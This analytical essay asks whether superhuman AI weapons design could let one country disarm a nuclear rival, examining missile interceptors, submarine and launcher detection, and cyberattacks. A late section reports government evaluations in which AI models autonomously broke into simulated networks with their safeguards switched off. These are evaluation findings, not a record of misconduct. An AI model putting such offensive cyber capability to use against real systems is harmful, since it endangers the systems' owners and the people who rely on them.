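| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

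These counts hold only if every interceptor works, the rival uses no countermeasures, and the defender leaves Alaska and some northern cities unprotected. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) use a simpler formula in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* to show what determines the number of interceptors needed. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time available, and the area it can cover grows with the square of its reach. Halving the time therefore roughly quadruples the number of interceptors needed.

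AI could save some of that time. Stein and colleagues consider delays of 45, 30 and 15 seconds between a missile's launch and the interceptor's departure. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, shortening the delay from 45 to 15 seconds reduces the number of interceptors needed by more than half. The shorter delay also leaves people no time to decide whether to fire, so the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

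The rival can shorten its missiles' burn by more time than the defender saves by firing sooner. One study from the 1980s found that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 60 seconds while losing less than 20 percent of its payload. If the burn is shortened from 190 seconds to 60, a defender that fires after 15 seconds needs about 15 times as many interceptors.

Faster interceptors would help, but a rocket must burn fuel to accelerate the fuel it still carries, so its launch weight grows very quickly with the speed it must reach. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that an interceptor reaching 9.9 kilometers per second would weigh nearly 20 tons. A superhuman designer could make the structure and the kill vehicle lighter, but the energy in chemical fuels would still limit how fast an interceptor of a given weight could go.

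People have previously misjudged how long interceptors have to reach a missile. Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from the late 1980s that the United States canceled in 1993, would have put about 4,600 small interceptors in orbit. In 1990 two of its supporters, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, argued that such interceptors would be worth their cost against the Soviet SS-18, a missile with ten warheads. They assumed interceptors would have 600 seconds after launch, until the missile released its last warhead. Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. Five seconds before Canavan and Teller's deadline, the missile would already have released nine of its ten warheads.

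### What Golden Dome would buy

Golden Dome revives the idea of Brilliant Pebbles with much cheaper rockets, but its aims have narrowed. Trump's original order covered attacks by Russia and China. In September 2026 the program's head, General Michael Guetlein, said its priority was defending against a surprise strike on national leaders or an attack by a rogue nation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing defenses. The second, due by 2035, is to add new technologies such as directed energy, which includes lasers.

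The tests are at an early stage. *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the first large ones checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. In August, 12 companies passed ground tests for orbiting interceptors, which involved moving data and running spacecraft engines. Flight tests begin in 2027, when the companies will have to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a new ground-based interceptor, meant to replace or supplement the 44 already deployed, has also passed two tests after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

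Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), with about 60 percent going to 7,800 orbiting interceptors. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* quotes the office's finding that all 7,800 together could engage only ten missiles at a time, with two shots at each. Each interceptor would cost $22 million and stay up for about five years before drag from the thin air at that altitude brought it down, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over 20 years. The budget office says that even this system would not fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

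Guetlein replies that outside estimators just scale up the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He may have a point, since the budget office had to guess at a design that the Pentagon refused to discuss with it. But he has also told Congress that the boost-phase interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable, according to Defense One (2026). Even the early work may run short of money. The Senate majority leader said in September that the next $18 billion was unlikely to come through, and Guetlein had warned that the effort would probably end if it got no more funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

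The budget office estimates that launch accounts for less than 5 percent of the interceptors' cost, so cheaper rockets alone would save little. Nearly all the money goes to the satellites themselves, which Pimpale expects AI to make cheaper to design and manufacture.

### The record in combat

Defenses against shorter-range missiles have been used in combat, and their results have improved. When Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and at American forces in 1991, Patriot interceptors stopped hardly any. A congressional committee later found little evidence that they had hit more than a few.

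On April 13, 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. The American Physical Society estimates that about half failed on their own, leaving roughly 60. About ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far from their targets to count as hits, which suggests that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the remaining missiles. The defense succeeded in that Israel suffered little damage, but the same interception rate against 1,000 nuclear warheads would let 200 to 400 through.

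Iran had also given advance warning of the attack, and its missiles were much easier targets than ICBMs. They flew at about three kilometers per second, less than half the speed of an ICBM's warhead. Most of Israel's interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where balloon decoys are useless. For reasons like these, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* says that success against Iranian missiles isn't evidence that Golden Dome would work. That is fair, but missile defense still improved a lot in 33 years, from a handful of hits in 1991 to a majority in 2024. AI that did the next 33 years of work much faster could plausibly raise hit rates much further.

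Interceptors have also failed together in combat. In November 2017, a Saudi Patriot battery fired five interceptors at a single missile heading for Riyadh's airport. All five missed the warhead, which exploded at the airport. If each interceptor had an independent 80 percent chance of a hit, all five would miss only about once in 3,000 attempts. Either the interceptors were much less accurate than that, or they all failed for the same reason.

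Even a defense with a good hit rate can run out of ammunition. In the 2026 war, Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles in under six weeks. Firing two interceptors at each missile would have taken about 4,400 interceptors. The SM-3 Block IIA, an advanced American naval interceptor, costs $27 million to $30 million, so 4,400 would cost more than $120 billion. Defenders can save ammunition by ignoring missiles that will land in empty desert and by using cheaper interceptors against easier targets, but they would not take those risks with nuclear warheads.

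### Would cheap interceptors be enough?

Pimpale's missile shield would have to do much less than the ones Reagan and Trump wanted. In Pimpale's scenario, a country with a large AI lead first destroys most of its rival's nuclear weapons, and tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors stop the rest. Stopping ten surviving warheads takes about 30 interceptors in the right place, compared with 6,000 for 1,000 warheads. But if a single submarine with 200 warheads escapes, it takes about 1,000 interceptors.

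AI might make the shield affordable against a handful of surviving missiles. At the budget office's price of $22 million each, the 16,000 interceptors needed against ten solid-fuel missiles would cost about $350 billion, and the country would have to replace them every five years. If AI cut the price tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts, they would cost $35 billion, which the United States could afford.

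The obvious response for a rival is to build more missiles. Pimpale replies that the rival would lose the spending race if a $100,000 interceptor could stop a $1 million missile. But even if AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, the defender would also have to pay for interceptors too far away to reach the missile, which this one-to-one comparison leaves out.

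The American Physical Society estimates that each extra solid-fuel missile in a simultaneous launch from one area requires about 1,600 more interceptors in orbit. Even if the price of an interceptor fell a hundredfold, to $100,000, those 1,600 would cost $160 million. An ICBM costs about $20 million by the study's estimate, so the defender would spend eight dollars for each dollar the rival spends. To break even, the defender would need interceptors that cost about $12,500 each, including launch.

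This calculation is somewhat biased against the defender. A missile also needs a warhead and a silo or truck, which raises the rival's cost. If the missiles take off from widely separated places, or several minutes apart, different interceptors can reach them. But the rival can choose to launch them all at once from a small area. China has already built 110 silos in one field about 50 kilometers across.

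Even a brilliant interceptor design would depend on very cheap rockets, because launch becomes an important cost once the satellites are cheap. The American Physical Society's group assumes that an interceptor and its supporting satellite together weigh about 600 kilograms. At the $500 per kilogram that the budget office expects from the next generation of rockets, putting them into orbit would cost $300,000, three times Pimpale's price for the whole interceptor. Elon Musk's goal of $20 per kilogram would bring that down to $12,000.

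Orbiting interceptors could also wait and attack during the midcourse phase, which Space Systems Command says is one of the American program's aims. With 20 minutes to fly instead of two, roughly one interceptor in five would be within range, rather than one in 700. That would greatly improve the cost-exchange ratio for the defender, but the interceptors would have to cope with the decoys. A defender would therefore gain much more from reliably recognizing warheads in space than from making interceptors cheaper.

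### Other ways to deliver a warhead

A rival that cannot get its missiles past the interceptors can attack the interceptors first. A 1990 study by the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Stein and colleagues cite, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles interceptors at a fortieth of the defender's cost. Real anti-satellite weapons are probably more expensive than the study assumed. But just before launching, the rival only has to destroy the satellites about to pass over its silos. It could also fire cheap unarmed rockets to use up the interceptors overhead, or explode a nuclear weapon in orbit to damage many satellites at once.

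An attacker can also use weapons that avoid space or spend less time there. A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft, often close to the ground, so an interceptor built to hit rockets in space cannot hit it. Russia is developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range, and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A submarine near the coast can fire a ballistic missile on a low, flat path that spends less time above the atmosphere. A country could also hide shorter-range missiles on a ship.

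Someone who believes in a long design lead can reply that AI would work on all of these at once. It could design cheap drones to catch cruise missiles, sensors to listen for underwater vehicles, and satellites that dodge or shoot back. The rival would be planning its countermeasures with much worse AI, and the leader might foresee most of them. This is a serious reply, because many past defenses failed for lack of engineering time and money, not because physics ruled them out. But the rival's best countermeasures don't require brilliance, since engineers worked out decoy balloons and fast-burning rockets decades ago. The defender also has to block every route, because the rival needs only one that works, and each new layer of defense adds cost and possible flaws.

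Orbiting lasers are probably the best candidate for stopping many missiles without huge numbers of interceptors. A laser's beam arrives almost instantly, and it can fire again at another target. The American Physical Society's group cites an estimate that a well-focused three-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile from about 300 kilometers away in 5 to 20 seconds. Reaching 1,000 kilometers would take about 11 times the power, or a mirror a little more than three times as wide. At that range, about one orbiting laser in 115 would be able to reach a given silo field at any moment. If each needed ten seconds per missile, it could disable 12 in two minutes, so a little over 1,100 lasers could cover 110 silos that all launched at once, compared with about 176,000 rocket interceptors.

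Nobody can build such a laser today. The group reports wide agreement that lasers able to disable ICBMs are more than 15 years away, though superhuman weapons design could make that wait much shorter. The rival could respond with tougher missile skins, or with boosters that burn out in 60 seconds, which would leave each laser only a few seconds to work. It could also switch to cruise missiles that fly beneath the clouds.

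Even the laser shield would need more than a thousand large satellites, and the version with rocket interceptors would need far more production. Keeping 16,000 interceptors in orbit with a five-year life means building and launching 3,200 a year, or about 60 a week, and that many could stop only ten missiles. A country that won this way would need both better design and mass production. Building more missiles of the old type might no longer help its rival, but a modest number of new cruise missiles or underwater drones could. A nearly perfect shield against a full Russian or Chinese arsenal, with all its ways of delivering a warhead, looks out of reach unless AI finds a way both to recognize warheads in space and to stop those delivered by other routes. Such a shield looks much more achievable against the few missiles left after a successful first strike, if the attacker can find nearly all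 the others before they launch.

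## Could new sensors find every hidden weapon?

A rival's missile silos are easy to find because they don't move, and satellites mapped them long ago. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks survive because they move around and the attacker cannot find them. They are fragile, since one torpedo can sink a submarine and a nuclear explosion three kilometers away can wreck a truck.

### Why hiding protects more than numbers

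If an attacker always knew where every submarine was, it could sink each extra one for far less than its rival spent to build it, even after paying for the vessel that fires the torpedo. A new American missile submarine costs roughly $9 billion, and a heavy torpedo costs a few million. The rival could triple its fleet and be little safer. Perfect sensing would come close to an advantage that no amount of production offsets, at least against weapons that depend on hiding. If submarines can still hide, a handful may be enough to deter an attack.

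Two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, started the modern debate with a 2017 article in the journal International Security. They argued that computers were weakening both main ways to protect nuclear weapons, which are burying them under concrete and hiding them. By their calculations, the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo rose from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent in 2017, largely because the warheads became more accurate. They expected satellites, drones and faster data processing to make hiding less effective too.

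Pimpale, who draws on their work, adds that missiles accurate to within a few meters could carry much smaller warheads. A first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But accuracy helps only if the attacker knows where its targets are, so the argument depends on sensing.

### Listening for submarines

Seawater blocks radio waves almost completely and weakens light quickly, so navies search for submarines mainly with sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

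In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) quotes Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how far away American equipment could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a gap about 250 kilometers wide in Japan's southern island chain.

| Listening equipment | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

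Missile submarines patrol slowly, so the shorter ranges matter most. Sensors that hear a submarine may also locate it only roughly. According to Finabel (2026), an organization of European armies, the American network of seabed microphones could at its peak place a submarine only within a circle about 97 kilometers in radius. Aircraft then had to search that area, which is about the size of Belgium.

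AI can pick out fainter sounds, but the detection range often grows by less than the sensitivity. When sound spreads in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a system that detects sounds ten times as faint can hear a submarine from about 3.2 times as far away. Where layers in the sea trap the sound, the range can grow by up to about ten times. Background noise can cancel these gains. Stefanick reports that shipping has recently been making the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, about ten times as noisy every decade.

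False alarms also limit what sensors can find. Suppose a network checks every square kilometer of a patrol area of 10 million square kilometers once an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the network produces 1,000 false contacts an hour, compared with perhaps a dozen real submarines. The operators can make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more submarines. They can also follow each contact over time, since a real submarine moves along a plausible path. But Stefanick explains that tracking software fails when there are too many false contacts for a given set of sensors, even with unlimited computing power, so only better data would help.

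Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies discussed most often in this debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary. In a related seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a nuclear-powered missile submarine), he based this judgment on what AI has demonstrated in unclassified research. Those results are good evidence about the near future but much weaker evidence about what superhuman weapons design could do.

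Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, so it can detect a silent submarine. Its range is often short. Stefanick gives 3.5 to 5 kilometers for one type in the Yellow Sea, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. The submarine can usually detect the pulses from much farther away and leave.

### Magnetic fields and wakes

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a good instrument can detect this from about a kilometer away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so an instrument ten times as sensitive has only 2.15 times the range. Some people claim new quantum sensors could detect a submarine from six kilometers, which would require 216 times the sensitivity of an instrument that works at one kilometer. At that sensitivity, natural changes in the magnetic field would cause many more false alarms. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry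 as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025) concludes that such sensors are unlikely to upset nuclear deterrence.

If the six-kilometer claim turned out to be right, an aircraft flying at 400 kilometers per hour could search a strip up to 12 kilometers wide, or 4,800 square kilometers an hour. A hundred aircraft could cover 3 million square kilometers, Stefanick's rough figure for Russia's patrol areas, in a little over six hours. But they would have to fly low over waters that Russian fighters and air defense missiles protect, and cheap magnetic decoys might fool them.

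Radar can image the surface of the sea but not what lies beneath it. A moving submarine leaves turbulence and underwater waves that sometimes reach the surface behind it. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into one sharp image, works at night and through clouds. Pimpale cites research showing it can detect submarine wakes in certain conditions, and proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to monitor the oceans almost continuously.

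Those conditions rarely apply to a missile submarine on patrol. Chinese researchers whom Stefanick quotes simulated such wakes and found that detection becomes much less likely when the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong. American and Soviet scientists began working on the problem in the 1970s. Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar can reliably search the open ocean, though a government that had solved the problem would probably keep it secret.

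### Can lasers see 200 meters down?

A blue or green laser pulse can enter the sea, bounce off an object and return to a detector above. Pimpale writes that lasers at certain frequencies can detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface, even stationary ones.

The technical literature doesn't support that figure for satellites. It may come from CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection*, which gives 200 meters as the current limit for lasers and credits it to ALMDS, an American mine-hunting system. But ALMDS works from a helicopter, and the U.S. Navy's *AN/AES-1 Airborne Laser Mine Detection System (ALMDS)* describes it as finding mines at or near the surface. Published measurements are all well short of 200 meters.

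| Where the laser is | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| NASA's ICESat-2 satellite | About 40 m |
| Ship | 80 m in clear water, 50 m in turbid water |
| Aircraft | About 100 m |
| Underwater | About 105 m |

In *SOLS*, Zhang, Chen and Mao (2022) simulated lasers on satellites and found that the beams could reach more than 150 meters underwater, but only in the very clear, nutrient-poor seas on either side of the equator.

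Better engineering increases the depth a laser can search only slowly, because water weakens light exponentially. Suppose the light loses 3 percent of its strength with each meter, a reasonable figure for clear ocean water. Searching at 200 meters instead of 40 adds 320 meters to the round trip and makes the echo about 17,000 times weaker. Ten times the laser power would add only about 38 meters of depth. Submarines can also dive below 200 meters.

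Covering the ocean would be just as hard. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 laser pulses a second, which takes two kilowatts of light, to hit a submarine three times in one pass. Each laser beam would trace a single line across the sea. If lines 100 meters apart were close enough to cross most submarines, covering 10 million square kilometers every hour would take about 4,000 beams overhead at all times. Satellites spend most of each orbit over other parts of the Earth, so the constellation would need about 200,000 beams. Clouds would still block the light, and they cover 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

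A laser in space that could detect submarines down to 100 meters underwater would still have some value. It could force them to stay deeper, where they have more trouble receiving orders. To launch their missiles, they would have to come much closer to the surface, within the laser's range.

### Undersea drones

If no sensor can see the whole ocean at once, an attacker has to send many short-range sensors to look. The chance of finding a submarine that moves around at random is

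P = 1 − e^(−NvWt/A)

where N is the number of searchers, v their speed, W the width of the strip each one covers, t the time and A the area.

Stefanick applies this to ten American attack submarines looking for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. He assumes that each target stays in its own area of 600,000 square kilometers, and that the Americans know these areas and send two submarines to each. Each searcher moves at 10 kilometers per hour and detects everything within 10 kilometers on either side. The searchers need about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding any given target. After 60 days, the chance that they have found all five is only about 10 percent.

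By the same formula, reaching 95 percent in one day would take nearly 1,900 searchers instead of ten. No navy could build that many attack submarines, but a country with advanced AI and robot factories might be able to build that many drones. Pimpale thinks such drones are the only way to track submarines after satellites have spotted them, and expects AI to solve the drones' main problem, operating without a crew.

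Energy also limits how long a drone can follow a submarine. Researchers at a Chinese naval academy calculated that a large American undersea drone with a better power source could travel 2,780 kilometers at about 9 kilometers per hour, enough to follow a slow submarine for 12 days. At 19 kilometers per hour, it would run out of energy after about 30 hours. Following a submarine across an ocean would therefore take a relay of drones.

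A drone that was running low on power would have to signal to the next one. Stefanick estimates that if the signal could travel 10 kilometers, the attacker would need about 100,000 drones to cover 10 million square kilometers, which he calls impractical. At $5 million each, the drones would cost $500 billion, before replacements. The tenfold fall in costs that Pimpale forecasts would reduce this to $50 billion, which a superpower could afford. Doubling the signaling range would cut the number of drones to a quarter. But Stefanick adds that even a 10-kilometer signal would need a loud source, which the submarine might hear. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is more optimistic about AI-guided swarms, but it too calls real-time data transmission in deep water a distant aspiration.

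Russia and China keep most of their missile submarines close to home, where their own drones and seabed sensors can hunt for intruders. If an intruder needed 60 days on average to find a submarine, and the defender's sensors needed ten days on average to find the intruder, the defender would find the intruder first six times out of seven. Russia has also advertised an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometers.

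China is also building sensors to find other countries' submarines. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer network across the western Pacific, reaching from the seabed to space. Stefanick expects this kind of technology to protect a country's own submarines before it threatens a distant rival's, because equipment is much easier to install, power and repair near home.

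### Missiles on trucks

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines, because cameras and radar work on land. In their March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI is well suited to finding them. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already supply more data than analysts can study. China drives its launchers through Beijing in parades, so an AI can learn what they look like.

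Finding hidden weapons depends heavily on how often the satellites pass over. Suppose a radar satellite can view anything up to 400 kilometers to either side of its path. It moves over the ground at about seven kilometers per second, so an average place comes into view about once every 25 hours. With 100 satellites the average gap is 15 minutes, and with 300 it is five minutes. But the satellites cannot image everything in view, because an image sharp enough to show a truck often covers an area only 5 to 30 kilometers across, and China is several thousand kilometers wide.

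If an attacker's last image of a truck-mounted missile launcher is five minutes old and the attacker's missile takes ten minutes to arrive, a truck moving at 40 kilometers per hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where it was seen. That is an area of about 310 square kilometers. One 100-kiloton warhead can wreck trucks over about 30 square kilometers, so the attacker would need at least ten warheads for each launcher, or 1,000 for 100 launchers. If the missile takes 30 minutes, the area grows to about 1,700 square kilometers and the attacker needs more than 5,000 warheads. The United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in 2025.

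These figures are too high for launchers that have to stay on roads. They also show how much an attacker could gain from better sensing. If satellites kept every truck in view and sent corrections to missiles in flight, one small warhead per truck would be enough.

Most of the defender's countermeasures are cheap. Radar cannot penetrate metal netting with holes much smaller than its wavelength, which is about three centimeters for many radar satellites. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting, building decoy trucks, and, in a crisis, shooting down satellites to create gaps in coverage. Winter-Levy adds that just driving faster increases the area an attacker has to search.

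Satellites can't see into tunnels, and Chinese media reported in 2009 that the country's missile force had dug about 5,000 kilometers of them. An attacker that knows where all the entrances are can try to bury them, just as it would target a silo, so a tunnel protects a launcher best if it has many entrances and some are secret.

Militaries have become better at hitting mobile missile launchers in war. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition pilots reported destroying about 80 mobile Scud launchers, but a later US Air Force survey could not confirm any of these kills. In 2026, Israel reported that 70 percent of Iran's launchers had been put out of action, which is a big improvement even allowing for some exaggeration. But the attackers controlled the air and had more than two weeks. A disarming first strike on Russia or China would have to destroy nearly all the launchers within minutes, deep inside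 well-defended territory.

### The chance of finding all of them

A small chance of missing each target adds up to a large chance of missing at least one. If a rival has 12 submarines and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each, the chance of destroying all 12 is 54 percent (0.95^12). With 100 launchers at 99 percent each, the chance of destroying them all is 37 percent.

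| Chance of getting each target | All 12 submarines | All 100 launchers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 54 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 99 percent | 89 percent | 37 percent | 32 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 89 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 99 percent |

The attacker does not need to destroy every weapon if its interceptors can stop a few missiles. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, one survives on average. If it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, an average of 0.6 survive, which is much worse for the attacker because each submarine carries so many warheads.

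The table assumes that misses are independent, in which case building more launchers helps the rival a lot. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of getting each launcher, its chance of getting them all falls from 37 percent with 100 launchers to 13 percent with 200.

The odds change if the attacker's errors share a cause. Suppose the attacker still finds each submarine 95 percent of the time, but misses only when a trick hides the whole fleet. It then has a 95 percent chance of finding all 12 submarines and a 5 percent chance of finding none. The average number of survivors is still 0.6, but the chance that none survive is 95 percent, compared with 54 percent when the errors are independent. Building more submarines of the same kind would not lower that 95 percent chance.

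Real errors would be a mixture of shared and independent misses. If there is a 2 percent chance that every submarine escapes for the same reason, and the other misses are independent, the attacker's chance of getting all 12 is about 67 percent. More satellites and drones could reduce the independent misses but might do nothing about the shared 2 percent. The attacker also can't measure that risk well. One of the 12 objects it is tracking could be a decoy, and the rival might have a thirteenth submarine that nobody counted.

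This uncertainty is central to Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A superhuman system might deserve that trust, but the president could not check its answer without alerting China.

### When the United States could track Soviet submarines

The US Navy was once able, or nearly able, to find almost all of a rival's submarines. From the 1960s to the 1980s, it often followed Soviet missile submarines from port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, later told historians that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

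American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones, so they could follow a Soviet submarine without its crew noticing. Geography also helped, because Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open Atlantic. The United States also had 96 attack submarines to hunt them with in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022.

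The Soviet navy learned how vulnerable its submarines were partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold it secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. It built quieter submarines and kept more of its missile submarines near home. Winter-Levy says that American tracking was better than people commonly acknowledge, but never good enough for a disarming first strike.

The Cold War case shows that a design lead can give one side an advantage for years, and that the weaker side may not know about it. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage in quietness over Russia or China, but he expects both sides' technology to improve in parallel, which wouldn't happen if one side had a long design lead. New submarines take many years to build, so a rival that discovered the problem would at first have to rely on decoys, mines and changes in its patrols.

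### Does AI help the finder or the hider more?

Asia Times argues that AI favors the side searching for hidden weapons. One strange sound in the ocean may mean little, but AI can combine it with data from hundreds of drones and other sensors, without tiring. Many clues that are each too weak to act on could add up to a confident detection. This is an advantage if the clues are independent and the rival has not planted them.

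Hiders can use AI as well. In a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal of RAND argued that AI could help hiders as much as finders, or more. An AI that can generate convincing fake pictures can also generate fake radar echoes, radio traffic and engine noise. Burdette and his RAND co-authors advise using AI for deception, which suggests that they also see large gains for hiders.

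Stefanick is less excited about AI deception, because simple deception already works without good AI. A navy can record one of its submarines and play the sound through an underwater loudspeaker. Shallow water filters out the high frequencies that would distinguish the recording from a real submarine at a distance, so even a perfect listener might have to come closer to check.

Forecasts of when the ocean might become transparent differ widely. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and Sanchez thinks a serious threat is highly unlikely in the coming decades. An Australian study, introduced in ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020), judged that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances. The Hoover Institution suggests that drones and new sensors might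 revolutionize undersea warfare in the late 2030s and 2040s.

All of these forecasts assume roughly the ordinary pace of research. At the tenfold pace Aschenbrenner imagines, 25 years of progress would take two and a half years. That could produce much better drones and perhaps a way of sensing submarines that nobody has thought of yet. But it would not make seawater clearer, and the attacker would still have to build an enormous network and spread it across the ocean. Stefanick points out that rivals would have warning of such a network and could prepare decoys and jamming.

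Mobile launchers that rely on camouflage and movement rather than tunnels are probably the most exposed weapons. Satellites can watch them without entering the rival's territory, and the remaining problems are largely data processing and cost, which AI could reduce. Small submarine fleets that patrol close to known ports are the next most exposed. American submarines are the hardest to find because they have tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean to hide in. A country that led the United States in AI would therefore have a much harder search than the United States would have against Russia or China.

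## Could software, biology or self-copying machines win without factories?

A nearly perfect missile shield or an ocean full of tracking drones would take a huge amount of building, however clever the design. A computer program, a pathogen or a machine that builds copies of itself might not, because each copy after the first costs almost nothing. A country with much better designers might therefore not need more factories than its rival.

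A weapon that is easy to copy is useful only if its owner can also make the first one without a large industry, hit only the enemy, trust it to work without a full rehearsal, and stop the enemy from retaliating.

### A cyberattack on a whole military

Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would prevent only cyber retaliation. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines an attack that would shut down whole militaries. The attacker would find flaws in the software behind the enemy's radars, aircraft, radios and supply system, and exploit them all at once.

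Building more weapons would not help the enemy, because every radar of a given type, including those still on the production line, runs much the same software.

In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that military testers had found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. In one test, two people gained access to a system within an hour and full control of it within a day.

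### What AI could hack in 2026

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports on the institute's hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

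*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. As recently as April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through an easier, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

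The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. But a military attacker would not have safeguards on its own AI either.

The institute agrees with OpenAI that both models reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI applies that label to a model that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help. The security company Irregular tested both models on challenges using real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class, "Elite".

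Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at exploiting software flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In April and May, 21 large organizations reported far more serious flaws than usual, but they had also started spending much more on the search. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

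### Isolated networks and attacks that work once

Even if breaking into a real network cost a hundred times the $168 it cost in the test, money would hardly limit an attacker, but reliability might. The test's 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. If a military depended on 20 separate networks and an attacker had a 78 percent chance of getting into each, the attacker would get into all 20 less than 1 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance for each, the attacker would get into all 20 82 percent of the time. Shared software would improve the attacker's odds, because one flaw might open several networks.

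Militaries also keep their most important computers off the internet. Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in cyberspace, but says that even such an AI would have no reliable way to reach an isolated network.

At least one cyberattack has reached computers with no internet connection and destroyed equipment. Around 2009, Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached such computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The operation took years of work, and Iran soon replaced the machines. Stuxnet also spread beyond the plant and infected about 100,000 computers around the world. An attacker that needed a person's help at each isolated site would find it very hard to strike thousands of sites at once.

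Some attacks work only once, because defenders who notice an intrusion study it and fix the flaw it used. An attacker therefore cannot rehearse on the real target without risking the whole plan. The attacker also has to keep the plan up to date as the rival's software changes. If an attack depends on ten particular flaws and the rival's routine updates remove 5 percent of flaws each month, the chance that all ten are still there is about 60 percent after one month and 5 percent after six. AI could keep finding replacements, but each new version of the attack would be just as untested on the real target.

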